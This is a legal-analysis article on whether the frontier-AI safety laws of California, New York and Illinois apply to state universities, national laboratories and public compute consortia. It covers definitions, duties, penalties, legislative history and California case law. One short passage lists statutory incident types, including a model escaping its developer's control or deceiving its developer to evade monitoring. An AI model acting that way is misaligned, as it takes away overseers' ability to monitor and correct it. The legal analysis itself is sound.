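# Coverage of public universities and government laboratories by US state frontier-AI laws

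## What the three laws require, and which public institutions are in question

Three US states have passed laws on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. All three put duties on "frontier developers", meaning persons who train general-purpose AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer must publish basic facts about its models and report serious safety incidents to the state. One with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

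Legislators wrote these laws with companies in mind, but universities and the US Department of Energy's national laboratories also train AI models. New York helps pay for a shared AI computer for academic researchers, and California has drawn up plans for one. Few writers have addressed whether these laws would apply if one of these institutions trained a model of the size the laws cover, and the answer depends on details of the laws' wording.

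### Where the laws came from

SB 53 is a smaller successor to SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to build a full shutdown capability into their models, undergo yearly outside audits and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines that rose with the cost of the computing. Newsom asked instead for an approach better grounded in evidence about how AI systems were developing. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the veto led to an expert working group, whose report stressed whistleblower protection and alignment with leading safety practices. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

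*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a multi-author report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers who regulate AI too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence. The companies hold most of the technical expertise, so they design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check their claims. The legislature's findings, at the head of the statute, give the same purpose and add the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The findings mostly concern industry and mention universities once, as part of the reason California leads in AI research.

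New York ended up with nearly the same law, but only after amendments. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December under a deal to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill put broad obligations on large models without being specific enough. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

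The original RAISE bill defined a "large developer" as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amended law uses California's revenue test instead. The change matters a good deal for universities because spending on computing is a fair measure of how much AI an institution builds, while gross revenue measures only its size. A university with hospitals, tuition fees and research grants can have very high revenue without building much AI.

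Illinois was the last of the three states to enact its law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, or on July 7, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The drafters borrowed most of SB 315 from the other two states and added a compulsory yearly audit, which SB 53 had dropped.

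### Who counts as a frontier developer

The three laws share their core definitions almost word for word. The definitions appear in SB 53 (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy); in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act; and in Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill, meaning the text as one chamber passed it. The two law firms' accounts of the signed Illinois Act match the engrossed bill on thresholds, dates and penalties.

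The definitions build on one another:

- A **foundation model** is an AI model with broad training data that is "designed for generality of output" and that people can adapt to many different tasks.
- A **frontier model** is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.
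- A **frontier developer** is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenues in the previous calendar year.

A scientific model can fall outside the three laws no matter how much computing it takes. A model that only forecasts the weather, for example, is not a foundation model because it lacks generality of output. This exclusion covers much of what government laboratories do with large computers, but not a general-purpose model for science.

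In California and New York, the definition of frontier developer also includes a person who has started a training run and "intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. A university in that position would be a frontier developer from the start of the run, before it had a finished model.

New York and Illinois define "person" with a list that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization", while SB 53 does not define the word. Much of the argument about state universities depends on that difference.

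The word "person" also matters for the revenue test, because an affiliate is a "person" that controls, or is controlled by, the developer. If a small computing centre in a large university system trained a frontier model, its own income might be trivial. Whether it was a large frontier developer would then depend on whether the system's revenue counted too, which, on the wording, it does only if the system is a person. None of the laws defines "gross revenues" either, so it is unsettled whether a state appropriation or a federal grant counts.

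A **catastrophic risk** is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. All three states exclude risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, an exclusion relevant to federal laboratories.

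A **critical safety incident** is harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that training produces), that injures or kills someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

### What a developer has to do

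Some duties fall on every frontier developer and some only on large ones.

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report when deploying a frontier model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| No materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
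| No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | Every frontier developer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Published safety framework | Large only | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large only | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Independent audit | Large only | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | Large only | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |

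The duties that apply to every frontier developer are light. A transparency report lists the developer's website and contact details, along with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A model card, the short technical description many researchers already publish with a model, meets this requirement if it includes those items. Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in California, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general in Illinois. In all three states, developers must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

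A developer must produce a transparency report only when it *deploys* a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party the model mainly so that it can develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment, and Illinois adds "researching" to that exclusion. So a laboratory that trained a frontier model and kept it in-house would not have to produce a transparency report in any of the three states, but it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

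Large frontier developers must do much more. Their safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes) must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased weights from theft, uses outside assessors, and handles risks from its internal use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also comply with the framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once it is in the document.

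The Illinois audit checks compliance with these framework and transparency duties. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and gets access to unredacted material. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial stake in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The disclosure statement is the clearest sign that the drafters had companies in mind. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer must file one before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The developer must give its business names, addresses, contacts and owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds 5% or more of it, and a publicly traded company must list everyone who holds at least half. A state university has no such owners, so the form fits a company much better. The laws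 could still cover universities, since a university could answer "none".

### Who faces the penalties

In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's original bill set these limits at $10 million and $30 million. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking their own framework. Illinois also penalizes skipping the audit.

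New York and Illinois also have a smaller penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement or leaving false information in one. The clause applies to any person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term neither law defines. The natural reading is that it still covers only large frontier developers, because only they have to file a statement.

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but none of the three statutes sets a civil penalty for failing to do so. The main exception is in California, where an employee responsible for safety can sue any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, for retaliation, and a court can order the developer to stop and award attorney's fees. Illinois rules out private suits under its Act. A low-revenue research body that trained a frontier model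 would therefore have legal duties but little legal risk if it ignored them, and its reputation might matter more to it than the statute. For a large state university, it is unclear whether one arm of a state can collect a fine from another.

### Which public institutions are in question

State universities are the clearest public bodies on the list. The University of California and the State University of New York (SUNY), for example, are each in a state with a frontier-AI law. They employ AI researchers, have well over $500 million in revenue, and belong to the same government that would enforce the law against them.

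**Private universities**, such as Stanford in California and Cornell in New York, do similar research but are not part of the state. They are nongovernmental organizations, so they count as persons even under the narrower definition in New York and Illinois. They are included here because their researchers often work alongside those of state universities, sometimes on the same machines. If the laws bound Stanford but not the University of California for the same experiment, the difference would need a justification.

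At a **contractor-operated laboratory**, a federal agency owns the site and pays a university or company to run it. Lawrence Livermore in California, Brookhaven in New York and Argonne in Illinois all work this way for the Department of Energy. A state may not regulate the federal government directly, but the contractor is usually an ordinary company or nonprofit. Under a clause that covers this situation, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer.

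**Public compute consortia** are the newest kind of institution in question. A state plans or at least partly funds these shared computing facilities so that researchers can use machines their own departments cannot afford. Universities in New York share Empire AI, and SB 53 itself contains California's plan for CalCompute.

Under SB 53, a 14-member consortium was to draw up a framework for CalCompute, a proposed public computer, by 1 January 2027. Four seats are for the University of California, other academic research institutions and national laboratories. The members are to make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California, and the consortium dissolves once it has delivered its report. These provisions take effect only if the legislature appropriates money for them. SB 53 also imposes duties on frontier developers, but it does not connect those duties to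 CalCompute, which someone might one day use to become a frontier developer. New York's legislature, by contrast, exempted Empire AI from its law by name.

These categories overlap in practice. A professor at a state university might train a model with a colleague from a private university, using a consortium's computer and a federal grant. Each law applies to a "person who has trained" the model, and it is not obvious which of the four institutions that would be.

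### Whether anything had changed by the end of 2026

California's legislature seems to have left SB 53's definitions unchanged in 2026. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* counts 22 major privacy and AI bills that Newsom signed, on subjects such as chatbots, data brokers, workplace surveillance and AI auditing, but does not list frontier models among those subjects. SB 1000, which Newsom signed on 30 September, is easy to confuse with an amendment to SB 53, but it changed the California AI Transparency Act, a separate statute about labelling images, video and audio that AI systems make. National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) sets out the changes.

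SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must take into account the views of academics and governmental entities, among others, but the legislature would have to pass any change. "Person" is not on the list of terms for review, but a new definition of "frontier developer" could settle whether a public university is one.

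California, New York and Illinois appear to be the only states that have enacted frontier-AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, published on 22 October 2026, lists those three. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also mentions two proposals, Michigan's H.B. 4668 and a Massachusetts bill, as part of the same trend towards published safety frameworks.

The federal government has been hostile to such state laws but has not yet displaced them. After an executive order in December 2025, the White House released a framework in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would override state AI rules. Two earlier attempts to do this through legislation had already failed, according to Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026). In June President Trump signed another order, setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. In late September, executives of the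 top AI companies met him in Washington to endorse industry self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. None of this obviously conflicts with the state duties, since a developer can join a voluntary programme and still obey a state law.

California was still complaining of a federal oversight "gap" on 18 November 2026, when it published recommendations for further AI safety legislation, which Varona (2026) reported as proposals in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. The state probably would not have done so if Congress had just taken over AI regulation. On 10 November, Ziosi treated SB 53 as a working law that the state was beginning to implement. The available evidence shows no court ruling against any of the three laws, but it stops in mid-November, so a ruling or a statute in the last weeks of the year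 is possible.

If Congress acts, California's law would be affected immediately, because SB 53 already does not apply wherever federal law preempts it. Even without preemption, all three states allow a developer to meet incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has designated. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits.

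## The case that state institutions are not covered

The main argument that these laws leave out state institutions depends on the word "person". Only a person can be a frontier developer, and the definitions of "person" in New York and Illinois seem to cover private individuals and organizations but not government bodies. On that reading, a state university in either state could train a frontier model without owing any of the law's duties. SB 53 leaves "person" undefined, so the argument in California has to rely on evidence of what the legislature meant to regulate. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the question in any of the three states, so this is only a possible reading of the statutes.

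### How New York and Illinois define "person"

New York's definition, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), lists an individual and then eleven kinds of organization, including partnerships, companies, corporations, associations and committees. It ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert".

The word "other" in "any other nongovernmental organization" implies that the companies, corporations and associations earlier in the list are nongovernmental too. Similarly, if a park sign bans "cars, vans, motorcycles and any other privately owned vehicles", most people would understand that it does not ban police cars, because "other" implies that the cars on the list are privately owned. Without "other", it would be much easier to argue that the sign banned police cars. The final phrase, about groups acting in concert, does not extend the definition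 to public bodies, because each member of a "group of persons" must already be a person.

The definition in Illinois's enacted law, Public Act 104-0538, is unchanged from the engrossed bill and differs from New York's only by a comma. New York lists a "business trust", a kind of company in which trustees hold the assets for investors, while Illinois lists a "business" and a "trust" separately. The comma may be a copying error, and it matters little here because any private business or trust would count in New York as a nongovernmental organization anyway.

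Another clause in the Illinois Act supports this reading of "other". A large frontier developer must name someone to answer inquiries from "the Agency or other governmental entities", where "the Agency" is the state's emergency management agency. Since the Agency is a governmental entity, the drafters used "other" there to group it with the bodies that follow. They had no obvious reason to use the word differently in the definition of "person".

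The phrase "other nongovernmental organization" does not exactly describe everything before it in the list, because an individual is not an organization. The Illinois drafters also used related terms loosely, requiring a privately held developer to list the "persons or entities" that own part of it, although "person" already includes most entities. A court might therefore hesitate to decide the question on one word. Still, every item except "individual" is an organization, and most are forms of private business.

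### Universities that are also corporations

The definition is hardest to apply to state universities that are legally corporations. State law makes the trustees of the University of Illinois a corporate body, and SUNY is also a corporation. Both states' definitions list "corporation" without a qualifier, so one could argue that these universities are persons and that "nongovernmental" limits only the catch-all phrase at the end of the list.

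That argument has some support. Courts often apply a qualifying word only to the nearest words. The drafters also did not write a plain exclusion, such as "'person' does not include a government body".

The reading that excludes state universities is still considerably stronger. The rule about nearest words has little force when "other" ties the catch-all to the items before it. The alternative would also mean that the laws apply to an incorporated state university but not to an unincorporated state department that trained the same model. Incorporation has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is, so it is hard to see why a legislature worried about catastrophic risk would draw the line there.

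Private universities such as Cornell would need New York's separate exception for universities even if the law did not apply to state institutions, so the exception does not necessarily mean that the legislature thought the law would otherwise apply to SUNY.

Illinois's rules on public records also fit private developers better. The Act exempts the unredacted audit report from freedom-of-information requests when the emergency management agency or the attorney general holds it. It does not exempt the unredacted copy that the developer must keep, presumably because nobody can file such a request with a company. State universities are subject to these requests, so a university that had to commission an audit might have to release the full report unless some other exemption applied. The drafters would probably have closed that gap if they had expected to regulate public universities.

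Even if state universities are not persons, their professors are, because each is an "individual." If a SUNY professor trained a frontier model, someone could claim that the professor was the frontier developer. The natural answer is that employees who train a model as part of their job do so for their employer, but the definitions do not settle the point. Coverage would also be uncertain for a nonprofit corporation that a state university set up to manage its research, because whether it was nongovernmental might depend on how closely the university controlled it.

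### Where the wording came from

California's vetoed SB 1047 defined "person" in exactly the words New York now uses, including "business trust". The match is too long to be a coincidence, so New York's drafters probably copied the California bill or worked from the same template. The bill's final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), shows how its drafters used the word.

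SB 1047 put duties on any person who trained very large models or operated a large computing cluster. Cluster operators had to collect the identity and payment details of any customer using enough computing to train such a model, and check whether the customer intended to train one. The bill also planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster. If "person" included public bodies, CalCompute might have had to run these checks on the researchers who used it.

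The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, does not seem to have had public operators in mind. He described the cluster rules as applying to "companies that provide cloud compute for frontier model training", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

The drafters of SB 1047 had considered that a government body might train a large model. One clause covered later uses of a model that "a federal government entity" had already "developed, trained, or used". An early version also let cluster operators give free or cheaper access to "public entities, academic institutions", and to noncommercial research. Both provisions named public bodies directly, but neither treated them as persons with duties. This suggests that the drafters chose the word "nongovernmental" deliberately,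 though it could also have come from a standard definition that they gave little thought.

SB 1047 would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee its rules, with two of the nine seats reserved for academics. Members could not have a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. A professor's salary is arguably a financial interest in a university, so the academic seats make more sense if the drafters did not expect to regulate universities. This is weak evidence, because the conflict would arise only if a member's university trained a model large enough to fall under the bill.

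The committees that analysed the bill wrote about it as a law for companies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the safety promises that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made to the White House, and called these firms "the very companies that would be regulated by this bill". It noted that only a handful of entities could reach the computing threshold.

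In the same analysis, the committee described universities as falling behind. It quoted a newspaper report that the technology industry had produced 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022 and academics only three. CalCompute was part of the bill's response. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the bill would not burden academics who use AI tools. This helps the argument only a little, because it does not cover academics who train frontier models.

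The second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), described the bill's risk assessments as the least Californians should expect "of an industry claiming to have their best interests at heart". The committee also rewrote the definition of "developer" to focus on persons in a position to comply with the bill, but did not change the definition of "person". A university that had trained a model could comply as well as a company could, so the revision does not exclude universities.

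Neither committee commented on "nongovernmental" when it discussed the bill's definitions. The record therefore shows that legislators expected to regulate companies, but not that anyone decided to exempt public universities. The record would also carry little legal weight outside California, because a New York or Illinois court would normally start with its own state's statute and treat committee papers from another state's vetoed bill as background at most.

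### What the legislatures were trying to regulate

In Illinois, the clearest statements of purpose are Governor Pritzker's remarks at the signing, quoted in WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). He criticized politicians captive to interests that profit from "the industry having no regulation" and warned against letting "a handful of actors" avoid accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people. Similarly, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary, says the Act imposes obligations on "large AI developers". None of these statements mentions public bodies, but they are weak evidence about whether the Act covers them, because neither the governor nor the lawyers were addressing that question.

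The Act's full title is "An Act concerning business", and New York put its law in the General Business Law. These labels fit the argument but add little to it. The Illinois General Assembly gave another bill with the same short title as the Act, SB 3312, the label "An Act concerning safety". That bill would have set up a consortium to plan ILCompute, a public cloud computer for the state, which is not in the AI provisions of the enacted law. If two versions of the same idea can have different labels, the label probably reflects how the legislature files its bills more than whom it wants to regulate.

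California has no definition to start from, so statements of purpose matter more there. The legislature's findings, which AGORA reproduces with the statute, describe a problem with companies. They refer to "industry actors" that do internal research on the effects of their own technology. According to the findings, major developers already publish safety frameworks as "an industry best practice", but some do not report consistently enough, so the law has to make reporting compulsory. Where the findings discuss future risks that SB 53 does not cover, the developers they mention are "smaller companies".

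Legislative analyses of the bill also described it as aimed at large developers. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025) described the July 2025 version as a light-touch law for "the largest developers of the most powerful models". The committee proposed adding a revenue threshold, then set at $100 million, to spare smaller startups. The revenue test suggests that the bill's supporters were not thinking about universities, since a university's revenue is a poor guide to how much AI it builds. The September analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), described the duties as falling on "large AI developers".

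After the signing, the office of the Governor of California (2025) summarized the framework duty as a requirement to describe how "the company" had incorporated safety standards. The statute uses the term "large frontier developer", which does not have to mean a company.

This evidence shows whom the legislators had in mind, but a law's words can cover more than that. The legislators may never have considered a university training a frontier model, in which case their silence was not a decision to exempt one. Some of the findings also support coverage. The legislature wanted to alert the public to serious risks from "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems", and a university's model could pose the same risks. Each year, reviewers of SB 53's definitions must also consider whether "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers, which would describe the University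 of California. The reviewers' duty to consult academics and governmental entities does not show that those groups are outside the law, because the reviewers must consult industry too.

CalCompute is better evidence, because it shows that the legislators who wrote SB 53 were considering the University of California and large-scale AI computing together. The university is the preferred site and may accept private donations for the project if it goes there, according to Bennett. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described the planned cluster as infrastructure for startups and researchers. The Act treats the university as a possible host, a source of advisers and a recipient of money, but never as a frontier developer. If legislators had wanted the university to publish transparency reports or report safety incidents, the CalCompute provisions would have been a natural place to say so.

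However, the CalCompute provisions do not mention the duties of startups either, and a startup that trained a frontier model on the cluster would clearly be a frontier developer. The legislature may have assumed that the general duties would apply to anyone who trained a model there. The provisions also call only for a plan, which must include recommendations on how to govern the cluster and who may use it, so legislators could have left questions about safety duties until later. The provisions make it somewhat more likely that the legislature did not mean to regulate the University of California, but they are much weaker evidence than the word "nongovernmental" in the New York and Illinois laws.

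## The case that California's law reaches the University of California

Because SB 53 does not define "person", its duties might extend to public bodies that the New York and Illinois laws appear to exclude. The University of California is a corporation, and lawyers ordinarily count corporations as persons. SB 53 also has no exception for academic research, and the university's revenue is far above the threshold for the law's heavier duties. If the university trained a frontier model, it would arguably be a large frontier developer.

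The text allows this reading, but no court, regulator or published commentator appears to have adopted it. The main objection is a California rule that general words in a statute do not normally bind the state.

### What the text supports

California's constitution entrusts the university to a corporation, the Regents of the University of California, which holds the university's property and can sue and be sued. The campuses belong to the corporation and are not separate legal entities. So if a UC Berkeley laboratory trained a frontier model as part of its work, the Regents would be the natural candidate for the frontier developer.

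Another provision of SB 53 gives this reading some support. In AGORA's copy of the statute, a transparency report must include a way for "a natural person" to contact the developer. The word "natural" would be unnecessary if "person" meant only humans, so "person" must include at least some organizations.

The CalCompute provisions are more useful because they distinguish public bodies from private ones. They call for a description of any proposed partnerships with "nongovernmental entities". The drafters evidently knew how to limit a term to private bodies, and they did not limit "person" that way. The bill's history weakens this argument. The partnership phrase was already in the March 2025 version, months before the duties on frontier developers were added, so the drafters may never have compared the two terms.

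SB 53 also has an exclusion for lawful federal activity and a clause on federal contracts. One could infer that the legislature considered governments and chose to protect only the federal one. However, both provisions are useful even if no government body counts as a person under the law. For example, a private company that sold a model to the military would want to know whether it had to assess the risks of lawful military use.

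### Whether the legislature removed a definition

Courts sometimes interpret a statute by looking at what legislators removed from the bill. If SB 53 had once limited "person" to private bodies and the legislature had deleted that limit, the deletion would be good evidence that the legislature meant to cover public bodies.

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records seven rounds of amendment to the bill between 27 February and 5 September 2025. The bill began as a statement of intent and then became a proposal for CalCompute and whistleblower protections. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the March version, explains that "developer" covered "only those persons" who had trained a foundation model with computing worth at least $100 million. The analysis does not mention any definition of "person".

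Amendments on 8 July added the safety and disclosure duties to the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, lists eight terms that the amended bill defined, and "person" is not one of them. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the September texts with the deletions visible. The drafters removed several definitions that month, including "dangerous capability" and "safety and security protocol", but the text they were amending did not define "person".

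SB 1047 had limited "person" to nongovernmental bodies, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, left that definition out of SB 53. The omission was probably not a deliberate decision, although Wiener may have wanted a broader law. The early versions of SB 53 were too narrow to need most of SB 1047's definitions, and the drafters seem to have written a new list of definitions in July. None of the committee analyses mentions a change in who counts as a person, and a plan to put new duties on the state's own university would probably have drawn comment.

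The analyses mostly discuss coverage in terms of companies. In the July analysis, Wiener states that the bill "only applies to AI companies" that have trained a model above the computing threshold. This is the clearest evidence in the bill's history against covering the university. He was describing an earlier version, but the later versions put the duties on a "person" in the same way. The same committee's analysis of the final version, also titled *SB 53* (2025), uses broader language, referring to "developers of the most powerful and expensive models" and to the "entities" subject to the bill.

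Wiener's July statement also helps the case for coverage, because he describes CalCompute as giving startups and researchers the resources "needed to develop large-scale AI systems". At least one legislator, then, imagined researchers building large models on a public machine, and the bill he wrote did not exempt them.

### No exception for research

New York's law has an exception for universities, but SB 53 does not. The closest provision in SB 53 is its definition of deployment, which excludes sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation, but this exclusion applies equally to companies and universities.

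The Assembly committee's July analysis suggests why the law has no exception for universities. Like the analyses of SB 1047, it presents CalCompute as a response to universities' lack of computing power. Legislators who believed that universities could not train frontier models had little reason to exempt them.

If the law left out public bodies and no exception applied, Stanford would owe duties for a model that UC Berkeley could train without owing any. Reading "person" to cover both universities would avoid that result. But a court might not find the difference troubling, because legislatures often regulate private organizations while supervising public ones in other ways, such as through conditions on their funding.

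SB 53 also instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. A university's model could pose the same risks as a company's, so a court that gave this instruction much weight would have good reason to apply the law to the university. But such instructions are common in California statutes and have not always been enough to bring in public bodies, as the school district case discussed below shows.

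SB 53's rules on public records only partly fit a public university. The law exempts incident reports and assessments of the risks of internal use from California's public records law. The exemption is for the reports themselves, so it might also protect the copies in a university's files. But a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted version for five years, and SB 53 does not exempt that version. A journalist could request it from the University of California, which would need another exemption to withhold it. A company would not face such a request, so the gap is a small sign that the drafters were thinking of companies.

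### How the revenue test would apply

A frontier developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The University of California's annual revenue is more than $40 billion.

SB 53 does not define "gross revenues", and a university's income is less uniform than a company's. The University of California receives billions of dollars a year from each of four main sources:

- **Patient care** at its hospitals is the largest. Patients and insurers pay for a service, so this is revenue in the same sense as a company's sales.
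- **Tuition and fees** are also payments for a service. Universities often report them after subtracting scholarships, but "gross" suggests the amount before that subtraction.
- **Research grants and contracts** are harder to classify. A contract to produce something for a sponsor resembles a sale, while some grants are closer to gifts.
- **State appropriations** are the most doubtful. Public universities record them as revenue, but separately from operating revenue, and a court might think that money from the legislature is not what the legislature meant by "gross revenues".

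The University of California would exceed the $500 million revenue threshold even if a court left out every grant and appropriation, because its hospitals alone bring in far more than that. The university's accounts run from July to June and the test uses calendar years, but no plausible adjustment would bring its revenue near the threshold. Whether grants and appropriations count as revenue would matter only for a much smaller public institution.

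The affiliate rule, which can make a small subsidiary count as large because of its parent, is also unnecessary here. A Berkeley computing centre has no separate legal existence, so if the Regents are the developer, all of the university's revenue already belongs to the developer.

The test was meant to spare small companies, which makes its result odd. The legislature raised the figure from $100 million to $500 million on 2 September, and the September analysis lists the increase among the changes that responded to the bill's opponents, who included the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups. Under the final test, a company with $400 million in revenue could train several frontier models and have only the lighter duties, while the University of California would have the full set for its first model.

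That oddity suggests legislators were not thinking of universities, but a strict reader would reply that they chose a total-revenue test, which the university meets.

### The rule that general words do not bind the state

California courts generally assume that broad words such as "person" do not include government bodies unless the legislature makes that clear. The rule protects the state from limiting its own powers by accident.

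The rule has an exception for cases where applying a statute to a public body would not interfere with a sovereign power, meaning a function that belongs to government, such as taxing or policing. There is then less reason to protect the body, so a court may read general words as including it. The case for covering the university depends heavily on this exception.

The California Supreme Court's decision in *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006) shows how the rule works. Families sued several charter schools, their operators and the school districts that had authorized them, claiming that the schools had collected public money while providing little teaching. One question was who counted as a "person" under the California False Claims Act, which allows triple damages against those who cheat the government out of money.

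The court held that the charter schools and their operators were persons but the school districts were not. The Act's definition of "person" listed individuals, corporations, associations and similar organizations but did not mention public bodies, and the court thought the listed words more naturally described private entities. It also reasoned that the Act's heavy damages could cripple a district's ability to provide public education. The court excluded the districts even though the Act contained an instruction to construe it liberally, much like SB 53's.

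Two features of SB 53 make *Wells* less damaging to the case for coverage. SB 53 has no list of private organizations from which a court could infer that public ones were left out. Its penalties are also much milder, with a maximum of $1 million per violation, or about one forty-thousandth of the university's yearly revenue, which is unlikely to stop it from teaching. On the other hand, the charter schools in *Wells* counted as persons because private organizations ran them. The Regents are also a corporation, but the state constitution provides for them and the governor appoints most of the board, which makes them more like the school districts.

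*Stone v. Alameda Health System* (2024) is a bigger obstacle. Two hospital workers sued over missed meal and rest breaks. Their employer was a public hospital authority that a county had set up as a separate legal body. A lower court allowed some of the claims because the authority lacked many of the usual features of a sovereign government. The California Supreme Court disagreed because it found, from the wording and history of the labour laws, that the legislature had meant to exclude public employers.

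*Stone* puts the legislature's intent ahead of the question about sovereign powers. Even if the university proved that SB 53 would not interfere with any government function, a court could still rule that the legislature meant to regulate companies, and Wiener's statement in the July analysis would support that ruling. *Stone* also makes it harder to argue that the Regents should count as a person just because they are legally separate from the rest of the state government, since the hospital authority in that case was legally separate too.

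Two earlier cases involved the university itself and reached opposite results. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that the state's limits on interest rates applied to the university when it lent money. Private bodies also lend money, and the limit did not take away any power of government. In *California Medical Association v. Regents of the University of California* (2000), a Court of Appeal held that the university was not a "person" that could be sued under the state's unfair competition law. The university is a corporation, and that law's definition of "person" expressly includes corporations, but this was not enough to bring the university within the definition.

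### Applying the rule to a training run

Training an AI model looks more like lending money than collecting taxes, since companies do it, private universities could do it, and the University of California would need no government power to do it. Under SB 53, the university could also still train any model and release it to anyone, provided that it published the required documents and reported serious incidents.

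The safety framework would be the most intrusive duty, because the university would break state law if it broke the rules it had written for its researchers. But SB 53 lets each developer decide what its framework contains, so the state would not be choosing the university's research or methods. This duty would be a lighter burden than the triple damages in *Wells*.

The university could reply that research is one of the main purposes for which the state supports it, just as schooling is the purpose of a school district. Rules about when researchers may release their work affect that purpose more directly than a limit on interest rates does. The university might also argue that its constitutional independence from the legislature protects it even if it counted as a "person" under the law.

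The argument for exclusion seems somewhat stronger. Statutes are usually assumed not to cover public bodies, *Stone* makes legislative intent decisive, and most of the evidence of intent concerns companies. But the question is much closer in California than in New York or Illinois, because California's law has no definition that the university could cite to support its exclusion. A court that found the duties light and the model dangerous could reasonably decide that the law covered the university, especially for incident reporting, where an exemption would leave the state uninformed about an event that had already hurt people.

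### Where California names the university

California's legislature can include the university by name, as it did in Section 1106 of the Labor Code. That section defines "employee" for the state's general whistleblower law to include people who work for the state, counties, cities, school districts, community college districts, the University of California and other public bodies.

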